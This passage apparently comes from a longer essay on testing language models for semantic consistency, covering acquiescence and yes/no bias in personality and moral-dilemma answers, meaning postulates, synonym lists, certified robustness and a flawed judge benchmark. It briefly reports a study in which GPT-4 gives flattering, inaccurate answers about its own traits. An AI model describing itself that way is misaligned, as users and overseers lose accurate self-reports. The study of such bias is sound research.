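Models that did better on invariance to synonyms generally did better on sensitivity to antonyms too, so there is no sign here that one comes at the expense of the other. But a more capable model could be better at both even if training for one harms the other. To find out, someone would have to train a single large model on synonym swaps and measure its response to antonyms before and after.

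## Opinions and self-descriptions under reversed wording

Opposites can also test answers that nobody can mark right or wrong, such as a language model's answer to "Are you outgoing?" If the model agrees that it is outgoing and, in a separate conversation, agrees that it is reserved, it has not described a stable trait. The two words are contraries, so a model could sensibly reject both. To accept both, it would have to mean them in different ways, such as outgoing with friends and reserved with strangers.

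### How questionnaires detect a habit of agreeing

Psychologists build this check into personality questionnaires by including reverse-worded items, statements that someone with the trait should disagree with. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Before averaging, the psychologist flips each answer to a reverse-worded item by subtracting it from 6, so 1 becomes 5 and 4 becomes 2. The table shows this calculation for three invented respondents.

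| Item | Outgoing | In the middle | Agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am outgoing" | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| "I enjoy meeting people" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| "I am reserved" (reversed) | 1, flipped to 5 | 3, stays 3 | 4, flipped to 2 |
| "I prefer to be alone" (reversed) | 2, flipped to 4 | 3, stays 3 | 4, flipped to 2 |
| Average score | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two respondents get the same score, but only one claimed to be in the middle. The other agreed with everything, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, and the flipped answers cancelled out the rest. This respondent would have scored 4 and looked outgoing on the first two items alone, but would have scored 2 on the last two.

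We can separate the trait from the habit by going back to the unflipped answers. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R is the average answer to the reverse-worded ones, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

habit of agreeing = (F + R)/2 − 3

For the respondent who agrees with everything, F and R are both 4, so the trait is 3 and the habit is 1. For the respondent in the middle, the trait is also 3 but the habit is 0. A negative habit score would indicate a tendency to disagree.

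### Personality tests for language models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people. They measured the habit of agreeing as F + R − 6, which is twice the value defined above. It averaged about zero for people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, though about one person in nine scored higher than GPT-4.

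In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 newer models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, a 300-item questionnaire that measures five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

They calculated the correlation between F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, a high F goes with a high R, and the correlation is positive. It was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people, depending on the trait, and between 0.61 and 0.81 for models. With r as the correlation, the habit's share of the differences between respondents is

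share = (1 + r)/2

This gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-worded items that contained a negation, so trouble with words like "not" does not explain the result.

The share measures only differences between models, so it would also be high if every model had the same strong traits, which could happen if they were all trained to be polite. But Meyer and colleagues report that the models clustered near the middle of the scale on all five traits, which counts against this explanation. A more serious limitation is that 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had a weaker bias, about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but roughly double on openness and extraversion.

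Some models disagreed too often, which may be more reasonable than it looks. "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a system without a body, so a model could disagree with both that and "I avoid parties", which is easier to defend than agreeing with both. The formula would still count the two disagreements as a habit of disagreeing.

Earlier researchers often took high reliability scores as evidence that models have personalities, but a respondent who agrees with everything also looks reliable if no item is reversed. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-worded items, the models' scores on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well items agree with one another, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, the agreement between items fell to about zero.

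Reverse-worded items do not catch every distortion. A model trained to make a good impression could agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, and those answers would be consistent even if they were inaccurate. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's bias towards flattering answers fell by only about half, from 0.81 points to 0.38, when every item was reverse-worded.

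### "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?"

People's habit of agreeing shifts their survey answers by an estimated 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun tested five models for the same habit by asking whether they agreed with a statement about a legal text and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. He concluded that in English the models lean towards "no" on both questions.

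His counts suggest otherwise. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each of the 3,394 English items, so the two columns of "yes" answers should add up to 3,394.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
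| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often, while GPT-4o leaned slightly towards "no". Llama 3.3 70B must have both agreed and disagreed with at least 1,020 of the statements.

Braun reached the opposite conclusion because of the baseline he chose. He also asked each question neutrally, as in "Valid" or "Void", and compared the number of "no" answers, whatever the wording, with the number of times the model chose the negative option. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid. Llama 3.1 8B chose the positive option 2,915 times on the neutral questions, so it should have said "no" to "Do you disagree?" about that often, but it did so only 1,390 times.

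### Moral dilemmas

The same problem can change the advice that a model gives. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my colleague's mistake?" and 60% of the time to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague's mistake?" It then recommends keeping quiet in 80% of cases with the first wording and 40% with the second, an average of 60%. Much of the preference for keeping quiet that appears with the first wording therefore comes from a tendency to answer "no" to either question.

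*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. In the first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The second study reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the action stayed the same. The models still favoured inaction, but all except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, are now old.

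Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed this up with ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model said whether it approved of a course of action in a dilemma and, separately, whether it opposed it. Its bias is

bias = P("yes" to "approve") + P("yes" to "oppose") − 1

which is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always says "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", so the model said "no" about 95% of the time. (This figure rests on fewer complete sets of answers than Huang had planned.) His breakdown of the bias implies that listing "no" first reduced it to −0.49, or "no" about three-quarters of the time. Sonnet was therefore drawn both to the word "no" and to whichever option came last.

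When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for which answer, Sonnet showed almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, had a bias of only −0.08 on the yes/no questions but a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict with letters. It tended to say it approved when asked if it approved, and to say it opposed when asked if it opposed. This is a habit of agreeing in the strict sense, and it did not show up on the yes/no questions, perhaps because a bias against the word "yes" cancelled it out.

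The wording mattered most for dilemmas on which a model had no strong view. Huang describes this with a curve:

P(endorsing the action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Suppose s is 0.2, and m is 0.2 with one wording and −0.2 with the other. With θ = 0, the model endorses the action 73% of the time with the first wording and 27% with the second. With θ = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. A test that contains only easy dilemmas will therefore make most models look consistent.

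Other details of presentation can change models' answers to moral questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

People are not perfectly consistent under rewording either. CBS News describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of a random sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half answered it with "forbid" in place of "allow". Far more people said "no" to "allow" than "yes" to "forbid". According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

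Each person saw only one version, so the experiment shows that the wording changed the distribution of answers, not that anyone contradicted themselves. The change may not even reflect a mistake, because "forbid" and "not allow" are only near-synonyms. Someone might think that a government should neither give such speeches its permission nor punish them.

A model that answers the two questions differently may therefore be responding to a difference that English speakers also notice. It should be compared with people who answered the same pair of questions, because people's tendency to say "yes" or "no" varies. Rugg's respondents leaned towards "no", Cheung and colleagues' respondents leaned neither way, and Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe a general human tendency to say "yes". If people's answers to the two questions differ by 15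 percentage points and a model's differ by 50, the human result does not justify the other 35.

Matching people is also not always the right goal. A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce Rugg's difference, because a pollster wants to know how the public would answer. But when someone asks a model whether to report a colleague, it should give the same advice however the question is worded, even if a friend would not. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that developers have to choose which human biases, if any, a model should keep.

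### Contradictions and reasonable changes of view

Longer answers are harder to compare than "yes" and "no". Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to do it with modal logic, which adds symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. They wrote four scenarios:

- You tell your mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the shop.
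- A library manager can spend money on busy branches or spread it across small ones.
- A hospital director funds care for ten dying children instead of a screening programme that would save 50 adults a year.
- A manager has to decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts that emphasised duties, three that emphasised consequences and three that emphasised character. Three fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each answered every prompt once, giving 108 answers. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers to prompts of the same kind.

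The highest reported rate of conflict is 78% (seven of nine pairs of answers), for the duty-based prompts about the mother with dementia. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for the duty-based prompts and 7 of 36 for the prompts about consequences.

The published examples suggest that many of these conflicts are not contradictions. In one pair about the mother, the first prompt asks whether it is right to lie and the second asks whether it is right to tell the truth. Llama 3.1 8B gave cautious answers to both, each acknowledging that the lie may be compassionate. The conflict is in the reasons, because the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues conclude only that the statements "do not completely align", which can be the case even when both are true.

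In the library example, the model called spreading the money "morally justifiable" in one answer and said in another that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable too. The translation turned the first judgement into an obligation. If spreading the money is obligatory, favouring the busy branches is not permissible, but if spreading it is merely permissible, both choices can be. The prompts also supplied different facts. In the first, small branches would benefit enormously, while in the second, an even split would reduce total library use. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences should take that difference into account.

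Two answers contradict each other only if they concern the same act, rest on the same facts and cannot both be true. If the facts differ, or if the second prompt adds a good argument, a different answer may be a reasonable change of view. Huang's questions meet these conditions much better, since the story stays the same and only the verb changes. The models also answered each question in a fresh conversation, so they could not have reconsidered an earlier answer.

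### What the answers reveal about values

A single "yes" or "no" is weak evidence of what a model values, because the answer may depend on the word, its position or a habit of agreeing. The models in Huang's study could still have stable views. He also had them rate courses of action on numerical scales and state their decisions in their own words. Two other models then recorded which course was chosen in each written answer, and they agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. For a typical model, the written decisions correlated with the ratings at 0.87.

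This is compatible with the results of Meyer and colleagues, who measured how models differ from one another. A model can rank one sacrifice as more acceptable than another under every wording, even if its questionnaire scores differ from another model's mostly because one of them agrees more readily.

Huang used at most 20 dilemmas, most of them copied word for word from earlier studies, so the models may have seen them in training. He also measured only the judgements that models wrote when asked, and a model could consistently disapprove of lying and still lie while carrying out a task. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' descriptions of their own traits correlated only weakly with their behaviour.

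## Why correct semantic relations are hard to specify

If a consistency test is based on a wrong decision about how two answers should relate, it penalises correct models or passes faulty ones. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) interviewed Kohli, who then led DeepMind's research on safe and robust AI. Asked whether anyone could formally prove that an AI system is safe, he replied that "you can only verify what you can specify".

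Kohli thought the mathematics of verification was hard but open to progress, and that deciding what to verify was the more critical problem. The simplest specification is a set of examples with their correct outputs, which is always partial because it doesn't define what the system should do with any other input. A more demanding specification requires the output to stay the same, or to change in a stated way, when the input changes. Both requirements of semantic consistency have this form.

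Kohli illustrated the difficulty with the word "car". Suppose you tell someone that a car has four wheels and can drive. A child goes past with a four-wheeled scooter, and your listener calls it a car. You add that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it. The explanation works only if you and your listener already share the concepts it uses. Kohli said that he could check a neural network against a concept if he could write the concept as an equation, but nobody has an equation for "car".

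### Meaning postulates

The cleanest attempt to write word relations as formulas comes from Rudolf Carnap, whose account of synonymy Mates attacked. In 1952 Carnap proposed adding meaning postulates to a formal language, each stating a logical connection between two of its words. Here is one for "bachelor" and "married" and one for "hot" and "cold":

∀x (Bachelor(x) → ¬Married(x))

∀x (Hot(x) → ¬Cold(x))

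The first means that for every x, if x is a bachelor, then x is not married. We can therefore test a model by checking that the probabilities it assigns to "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is married" add up to no more than 1.

Carnap held that whoever designs a formal language chooses such postulates. Nobody designed English, so we have to find out which postulates its speakers already follow, and Quine's complaint about circular definitions applies again. Even without that problem, the two formulas omit much of what a tester needs.

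Meaning postulates such as "bachelors are unmarried" leave out word sense. A married woman can be a bachelor of arts. We can keep the postulate true by using one symbol for unmarried men and another for graduates. But a language model receives the word "bachelor", not a symbol, and the postulate doesn't help it choose between the two senses.

They also leave out context. The same soup can be hot at noon and cold at two o'clock. A day at 30 °C is hot, but an oven at 30 °C is cold. We could add a time t and a comparison group c:

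∀x ∀t ∀c (Hot(x, t, c) → ¬Cold(x, t, c))

This is more accurate, but to apply it to two sentences we have to work out t and c for each, and speakers seldom mention either.

The postulate for "hot" and "cold" doesn't place "warm" between them, so we can't use it to show that a change from "hot" to "warm" should matter less than a change from "hot" to "cold". It also permits only conclusions that hold without exception, and the step from "Priya is not happy" to "Priya is unhappy" has exceptions. If we wrote that step as a postulate, adding "She is not unhappy either" would be a contradiction, but if we left it out, a model that never made the inference would pass the test.

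Correct relations are also hard to specify because there are so many word pairs. The vocabulary used for counter-fitting had 76,427 words, which form about 2.9 billion pairs. Someone has to find the minority of pairs that need a postulate.

### Word lists as answer keys

Testers usually take the relations from a database such as WordNet or ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts and relations between words. Jang and colleagues used ConceptNet to grade models' completions of sentences such as "Happy is the synonym of ___". They counted an answer as an error only if ConceptNet listed it as an antonym. An antonym missing from ConceptNet would therefore not count as an error, so gaps in the database make models look better than they are.

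Wrong or obscure entries in a reference list make a model look worse than it is. One of the standard antonym lists pairs "frog" with "English", so a model that sensibly doesn't treat them as opposites would lose points.

Neither database shows which sentences allow a safe swap. WordNet separates the senses of a word, so it can list different synonyms for "fine" as praise and "fine" as a penalty. But a program still has to choose the right sense for each sentence, which is part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

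A list of word pairs also can't represent changes that preserve meaning only in combination. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes two kinds of paraphrase that use an antonym. In one, which applies to comparisons, the two things compared swap places. In the other, a second antonym or a negation elsewhere in the sentence cancels the change, so "a tune that is easy to remember" becomes "a tune that is hard to forget". Many speakers would still hear a difference between these phrases, because "hard to forget" may suggest that they want to forget the tune.

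Researchers have also used counter-fitted vectors to choose the permitted swaps, allowing one word to replace another if their vectors are close enough. The distances in one embedding then become the standard for judging another model. "Bride" and "groom", for example, were still too close after counter-fitting. If a test permits that swap, it rewards a model for ignoring the difference in meaning.

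La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, point out that "good" and "bad" are often neighbours in embeddings, so replacing a word with a permitted neighbour can change the correct answer. They say that most research on robustness in language processing has nonetheless defined robustness narrowly, as a stable output after small changes to the text, and name Morris and others (2020) among the few who explicitly objected.

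### What a certificate guarantees

Once we have a list of permitted swaps, we might want to prove that none of them changes the answer. Trying every combination is rarely possible. A ten-word review with five permitted replacements for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation to cover every version in one calculation. The method tracks the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take. Kohli compared this kind of reasoning to describing a room, which contains infinitely many points but can be enclosed by the planes of its walls, floor and ceiling.

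Take the two-word review "good film", and suppose that "fine" may replace "good" and "movie" may replace "film". These vectors are invented:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 3 | 1 |
| "fine" | 4 | 2 |
| "film" | 1 | 1 |
| "movie" | 2 | 1 |

The classifier adds the vectors of the two words, subtracts the second total from the first, and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The calculation has three steps:

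1. Find the range of each number at each position. For "good" or "fine", the first number is between 3 and 4 and the second is between 1 and 2. For "film" or "movie", the first is between 1 and 2 and the second is always 1.
2. Add the ranges. The first total is between 4 and 6, and the second is between 2 and 3.
3. Find the range of the score. The lowest possible score is 4 − 3 = 1, and the highest is 6 − 2 = 4.

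Even the lowest score is above zero, so all four versions are certain to get the label "positive". We can confirm this by hand, since "good film" and "fine film" score 2 and the two versions with "movie" score 3.

The true minimum is 2, but the calculation gave 1 because it combined the first number of "good" with the second number of "fine". In a deep network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use with BERT. Training a network to keep its worst-case error low, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* does, can tighten the bounds.

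Suppose the list also allows "bad", with the vector (1, 3), to replace "good". The lowest score is now −2, so the certificate fails. It should fail, because "bad film" is a negative review and the classifier labels it as one. But a developer who trusts the list will mistake this for a weakness and train the network to remove it. If the training succeeds, the classifier will label "bad film" positive, and the certificate will be mathematically valid.

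The certificate also doesn't cover "enjoyable film" if "enjoyable" is missing from the synonym list. A certificate for synonyms shows only that the model's prediction stays the same when synonyms are swapped. The same calculation could show that every version of "bad film" gets a negative score, but that would require a reliable list of antonyms.

Even when every pair in a synonym list is reasonable, a method that chains the pairs together can link unrelated words. "Good" can mean "fine", and "fine" can mean "thin", as in a fine thread, but "good" never means "thin". *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER, a method based on random word swaps, for connecting many unrelated words through such chains. In the paper's comparison, SAFER's ordinary accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% before the method gained some robustness. The paper's own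 method certified 90.6% of restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and 76.5% of film reviews from IMDB. These figures are impressive as proofs, but we can't treat them as measures of semantic consistency without inspecting the lists of swaps.

### Rules in place of swaps

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that word swaps cover too little of language. A certificate for "the movie was good" may also apply to "the film was nice", but replacing single words cannot turn the sentence into "an enjoyable thriller".

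They propose testing models against linguistic rules instead. A rule takes a text and a task, and generates new texts that contain some feature of language, such as negation. An oracle, an imaginary judge that is always right, supplies the correct labels and rejects any text that doesn't belong to the task, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto among film reviews. If p is the model's accuracy on the original text and p′ is its accuracy on the generated ones, the model is robust to the rule when

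average of p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. For "the movie was good", their negation rule can generate "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label changes from positive to negative, so a robust model has to change its answer. The definition can therefore cover both invariance and sensitivity. The price is that, unlike an ordinary consistency test, it needs the correct label for every generated text.

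La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested four types of small network, each with about 40,000 parameters. All labelled about 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly but only 40% to 48% of negated ones, which is no better than guessing. Training with interval bounds didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on negation rose from 38% to at most 50% in one type of network and stayed close to 40% in another. A fine-tuned BERT reached 79%. These models are now very old, but the comparison supports the point that stability under small changes to word vectors is not the same as handling negation.

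No oracle exists to supply correct labels, so the researchers wrote sentence templates and assigned the labels themselves. One template produces reviews such as "This comedy movie is not very bad" and labels them positive. Another produces "It is false that this comedy movie is very good" and labels it negative. The negative label is fairly safe, but the positive one is doubtful because a film that is "not very bad" may still be somewhat bad. A model that labels it negative is marked wrong for a defensible answer. The templates have the same weakness as the word lists, because someone had to decide what the sentences mean.

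### Regions that contain few sentences

*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) starts with proposed laws that would require a chatbot to admit that it is not human when a user asks. To comply, the chatbot has to recognise the question in any wording, including "Are you a Robot?", "Aren't you a chatbot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?"

One approach is to draw a small ball around the embedding of a known question and prove that the network gives every point in the ball the same label. This makes sense for images, because nearly any small change to the pixels gives another image. But sentences are discrete, so most points in the ball are not the embedding of any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. It appeared in the two-word example, where the lowest score of 1 came from the totals 4 and 3, which no permitted pair of words produces.

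They found that a smaller ball is easier to verify but contains fewer new sentences, while a larger ball contains more but is harder to verify. If a ball contains no other sentences, even a correct proof about it is useless.

Their solution is to build the region from rewordings of a question. They embed the question and several rewordings, then enclose all the points in a box, which they rotate to fit more closely. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, would fit most tightly, but it takes too much computation when the embeddings have many dimensions. The boxes were easier to verify than the balls and also captured more unseen sentences. The improvement came partly from the boxes' better size and partly from their shape.

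The boxes depend on correct rewordings. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rewording drops the question of whether the user is talking to a machine. If its embedding lies in the verified region, the network is guaranteed to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend human evaluation of the rewordings and report how often a verified region includes sentences of the wrong kind.

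Their example questions "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" belong to the same class, so a classifier should label them alike. But an honest chatbot should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

### When the answer depends on the picture

Knowing that two words are opposites isn't enough to determine whether or how a model's answer should change when one replaces the other. Suppose we show a model a picture and ask, "What colour is the big box?" Then we replace "big" with "small". If the picture contains a big red box and a small blue one, the answer should change from "red" to "blue". If both boxes are red, it should stay the same. If there is only one box, the second question may have no answer, or the person asking may be referring to that box.

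*PARC* (2025), a framework for testing models that answer questions about images, includes instructions for rewriting a question to ask for the opposite. The table adds the relation the answers would have to satisfy.

| Original question | Opposite question | Required relation between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Which apple is closer to the camera?" (two apples) | "Which apple is farther from the camera?" | the other apple |
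| The same question with three apples | The same opposite | a different apple, but the original answer doesn't determine which |
| "In what direction is Chile from Peru?" | "In what direction is Peru from Chile?" | the reverse direction |
| "What colour is the big box?" | "What colour is the small box?" | depends on the picture |

The question about Chile contains no antonym, so we form its opposite by exchanging the two countries, as with "bought" and "sold". If we know how many apples there are, we can check the answers in the first three rows against each other without looking at the picture. We need the picture to check the answers in the last row, so the consistency test becomes an ordinary test of accuracy there.

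### How a reversed instruction misled a test

A wrong relation can enter a test unnoticed, as happened in the first version of the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues. They had nine language models judge the same items under different instructions. Two of the five instructions for factuality were "Is this factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors)."

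If a response is false, a good judge should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The scoring program only checked whether the two answers matched, so it recorded a disagreement. It applied an invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same, when it should have applied a sensitivity test, in which the answer should switch between "yes" and "no".

Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately included the reversed instruction because people reword prompts like this in practice. They thought a failure to handle it would be worth measuring, but the program counted correct handling as a failure.

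They also used GPT-4o-mini to check all 125 pairs of factuality prompts, and it rejected six as not equivalent. On the remaining 119 pairs, eight of the nine judges were self-consistent about 63% of the time.

We can work out where that number comes from. Five instructions form ten pairs, and four of the ten include the reversed instruction. If the test used each pairing equally often, 50 of the 125 pairs were reversed. If all six rejected pairs were among those, 44 remained, and a judge that answered perfectly would have matched on the other 75:

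75 / 119 = 0.630

The judges were apparently almost perfectly consistent, and a perfectly consistent judge would score 63% on the test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for the reversal, the eight judges' scores rose to 100%. The ninth judge, a Mistral model, had looked the most consistent at 71%, but after the correction it had the lowest score, 88%.

The nine judges came from several companies and differed widely on another task, yet nearly all of them changed their answers at the same rate on factuality. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that a rate shared across models must come from the test. The shared rate alone does not prove this, because models trained on similar text could share a weakness, but a breakdown by instruction confirmed it. Nearly all nine judges gave different answers when a pair included the reversed instruction, and almost none did on the other pairs.

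They have since withdrawn the data, so the percentages are no longer evidence about the judges, but they stand by the reasoning. In the current version, all instructions for a task call for the same answers in the same direction. They could have kept the reversed instruction and translated its answers before comparing them. They acknowledge that leaving it out makes the test easier, because reversed questions are among the hardest to handle consistently.

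The rebuilt test also had faults at first. The program that assigned instructions to items happened to alternate them in step with the correct answers, so anyone who knew an item's instructions could have deduced its answer. Some responses also appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge who reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half the preference items. The researchers found these faults by checking how well a program with no understanding would score, such as one that always picks the longer response, and by looking for rules that predicted the answers.

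### Human checks, graded relations and learned rules

The most obvious remedy is to have people check each pair. They can catch mistakes about word sense and context that a database can't, such as a reworded question about chatting to a human that no longer asks what the user is talking to. But they have to be asked the right question. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether two prompts were equivalent in meaning and whether both asked a judge to do the same thing. The reversed instruction does still ask the judge to check the facts, so passing it was defensible. People might well have passed it too. A better question would have been whether a correct judge should give the same word in reply to both prompts.

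Human checks are also slow, and people disagree about borderline cases. Including only the pairs they agree on reduces this second problem but leaves few difficult pairs in the test. The current version of the judge test has only 40 pairs of instructions, so several people could check them in an afternoon.

Graded relations avoid some of the disagreement by requiring less. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, describe a test as a change to the input together with a required relation between the outputs. Earlier work, they found, used only three such relations:

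- **Equivalence:** the most probable label stays the same.
- **Similarity:** a measure of likeness between the two answers is above a threshold θ.
- **Order:** one output has a lower score than the other.

Order suits words that differ in degree. We can require that "The film was fine" score no higher than "The film was good" and higher than "The film was bad", without deciding how many stars it deserves. But a classifier could satisfy this requirement with scores of 0.51 for "good", 0.50 for "fine" and 0.49 for "bad", which barely distinguish the three reviews. Similarity requires the tester to choose θ, and the result may depend on that choice.

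Manino and colleagues also devised a test that does not require knowing whether a change should raise or lower a model's score. They added the same sentence to two film reviews and required the review that had scored higher before to still score higher. Their 10,605 reviews gave over 112 million possible pairs. Depending on the added sentence, a version of RoBERTa broke this rule for 4.5% to 10% of pairs.

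Adding "My friends were happy, though." produced the most violations. The researchers treated the added sentences as neutral, but "though" suggests that the writer was not happy. This could reasonably lower the score of a lukewarm review more than that of a scathing one, whose score is already low. Some of the 10% counted as violations may therefore be correct behaviour. "Here is my review:", which has no such implication, produced the fewest violations.

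The remaining option is to give a model the rules in plain language and let it work out how they apply. For example, *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) includes the rule that "more X" means the same as "less antonym(X)", so "How can I become more patient?" should match "How can I become less impatient?" The rule is sensible, although someone who asks the second question probably thinks of themselves as impatient.

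The paper also gives each rule in a longer form, and some of the longer forms are wrong. The longer form of this rule describes becoming "less X" as the antonym of becoming "more X". That is true, but the original rule was about sameness of meaning, while this version is about opposites and no longer mentions the antonym of X. A model that followed it would not learn how "patient" and "impatient" are related.

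Another rule, in its longer form, is that adding a modifier such as "really" or "actually" to a question leaves its meaning unchanged, provided that the modifier does not change the meaning. This is true by definition, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular modifier changes the meaning. For example, "Did he explode?" and "Did he literally explode?" may have different answers if he only lost his temper.

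One advantage of plain-language rules over lists of word pairs is that there are far fewer to check. A person can read a few dozen rules and try each on several examples, as we just did with "literally". But a model also has to interpret the rule, and if it misunderstands "opposite" in the test questions, it may misunderstand it in the rule too.
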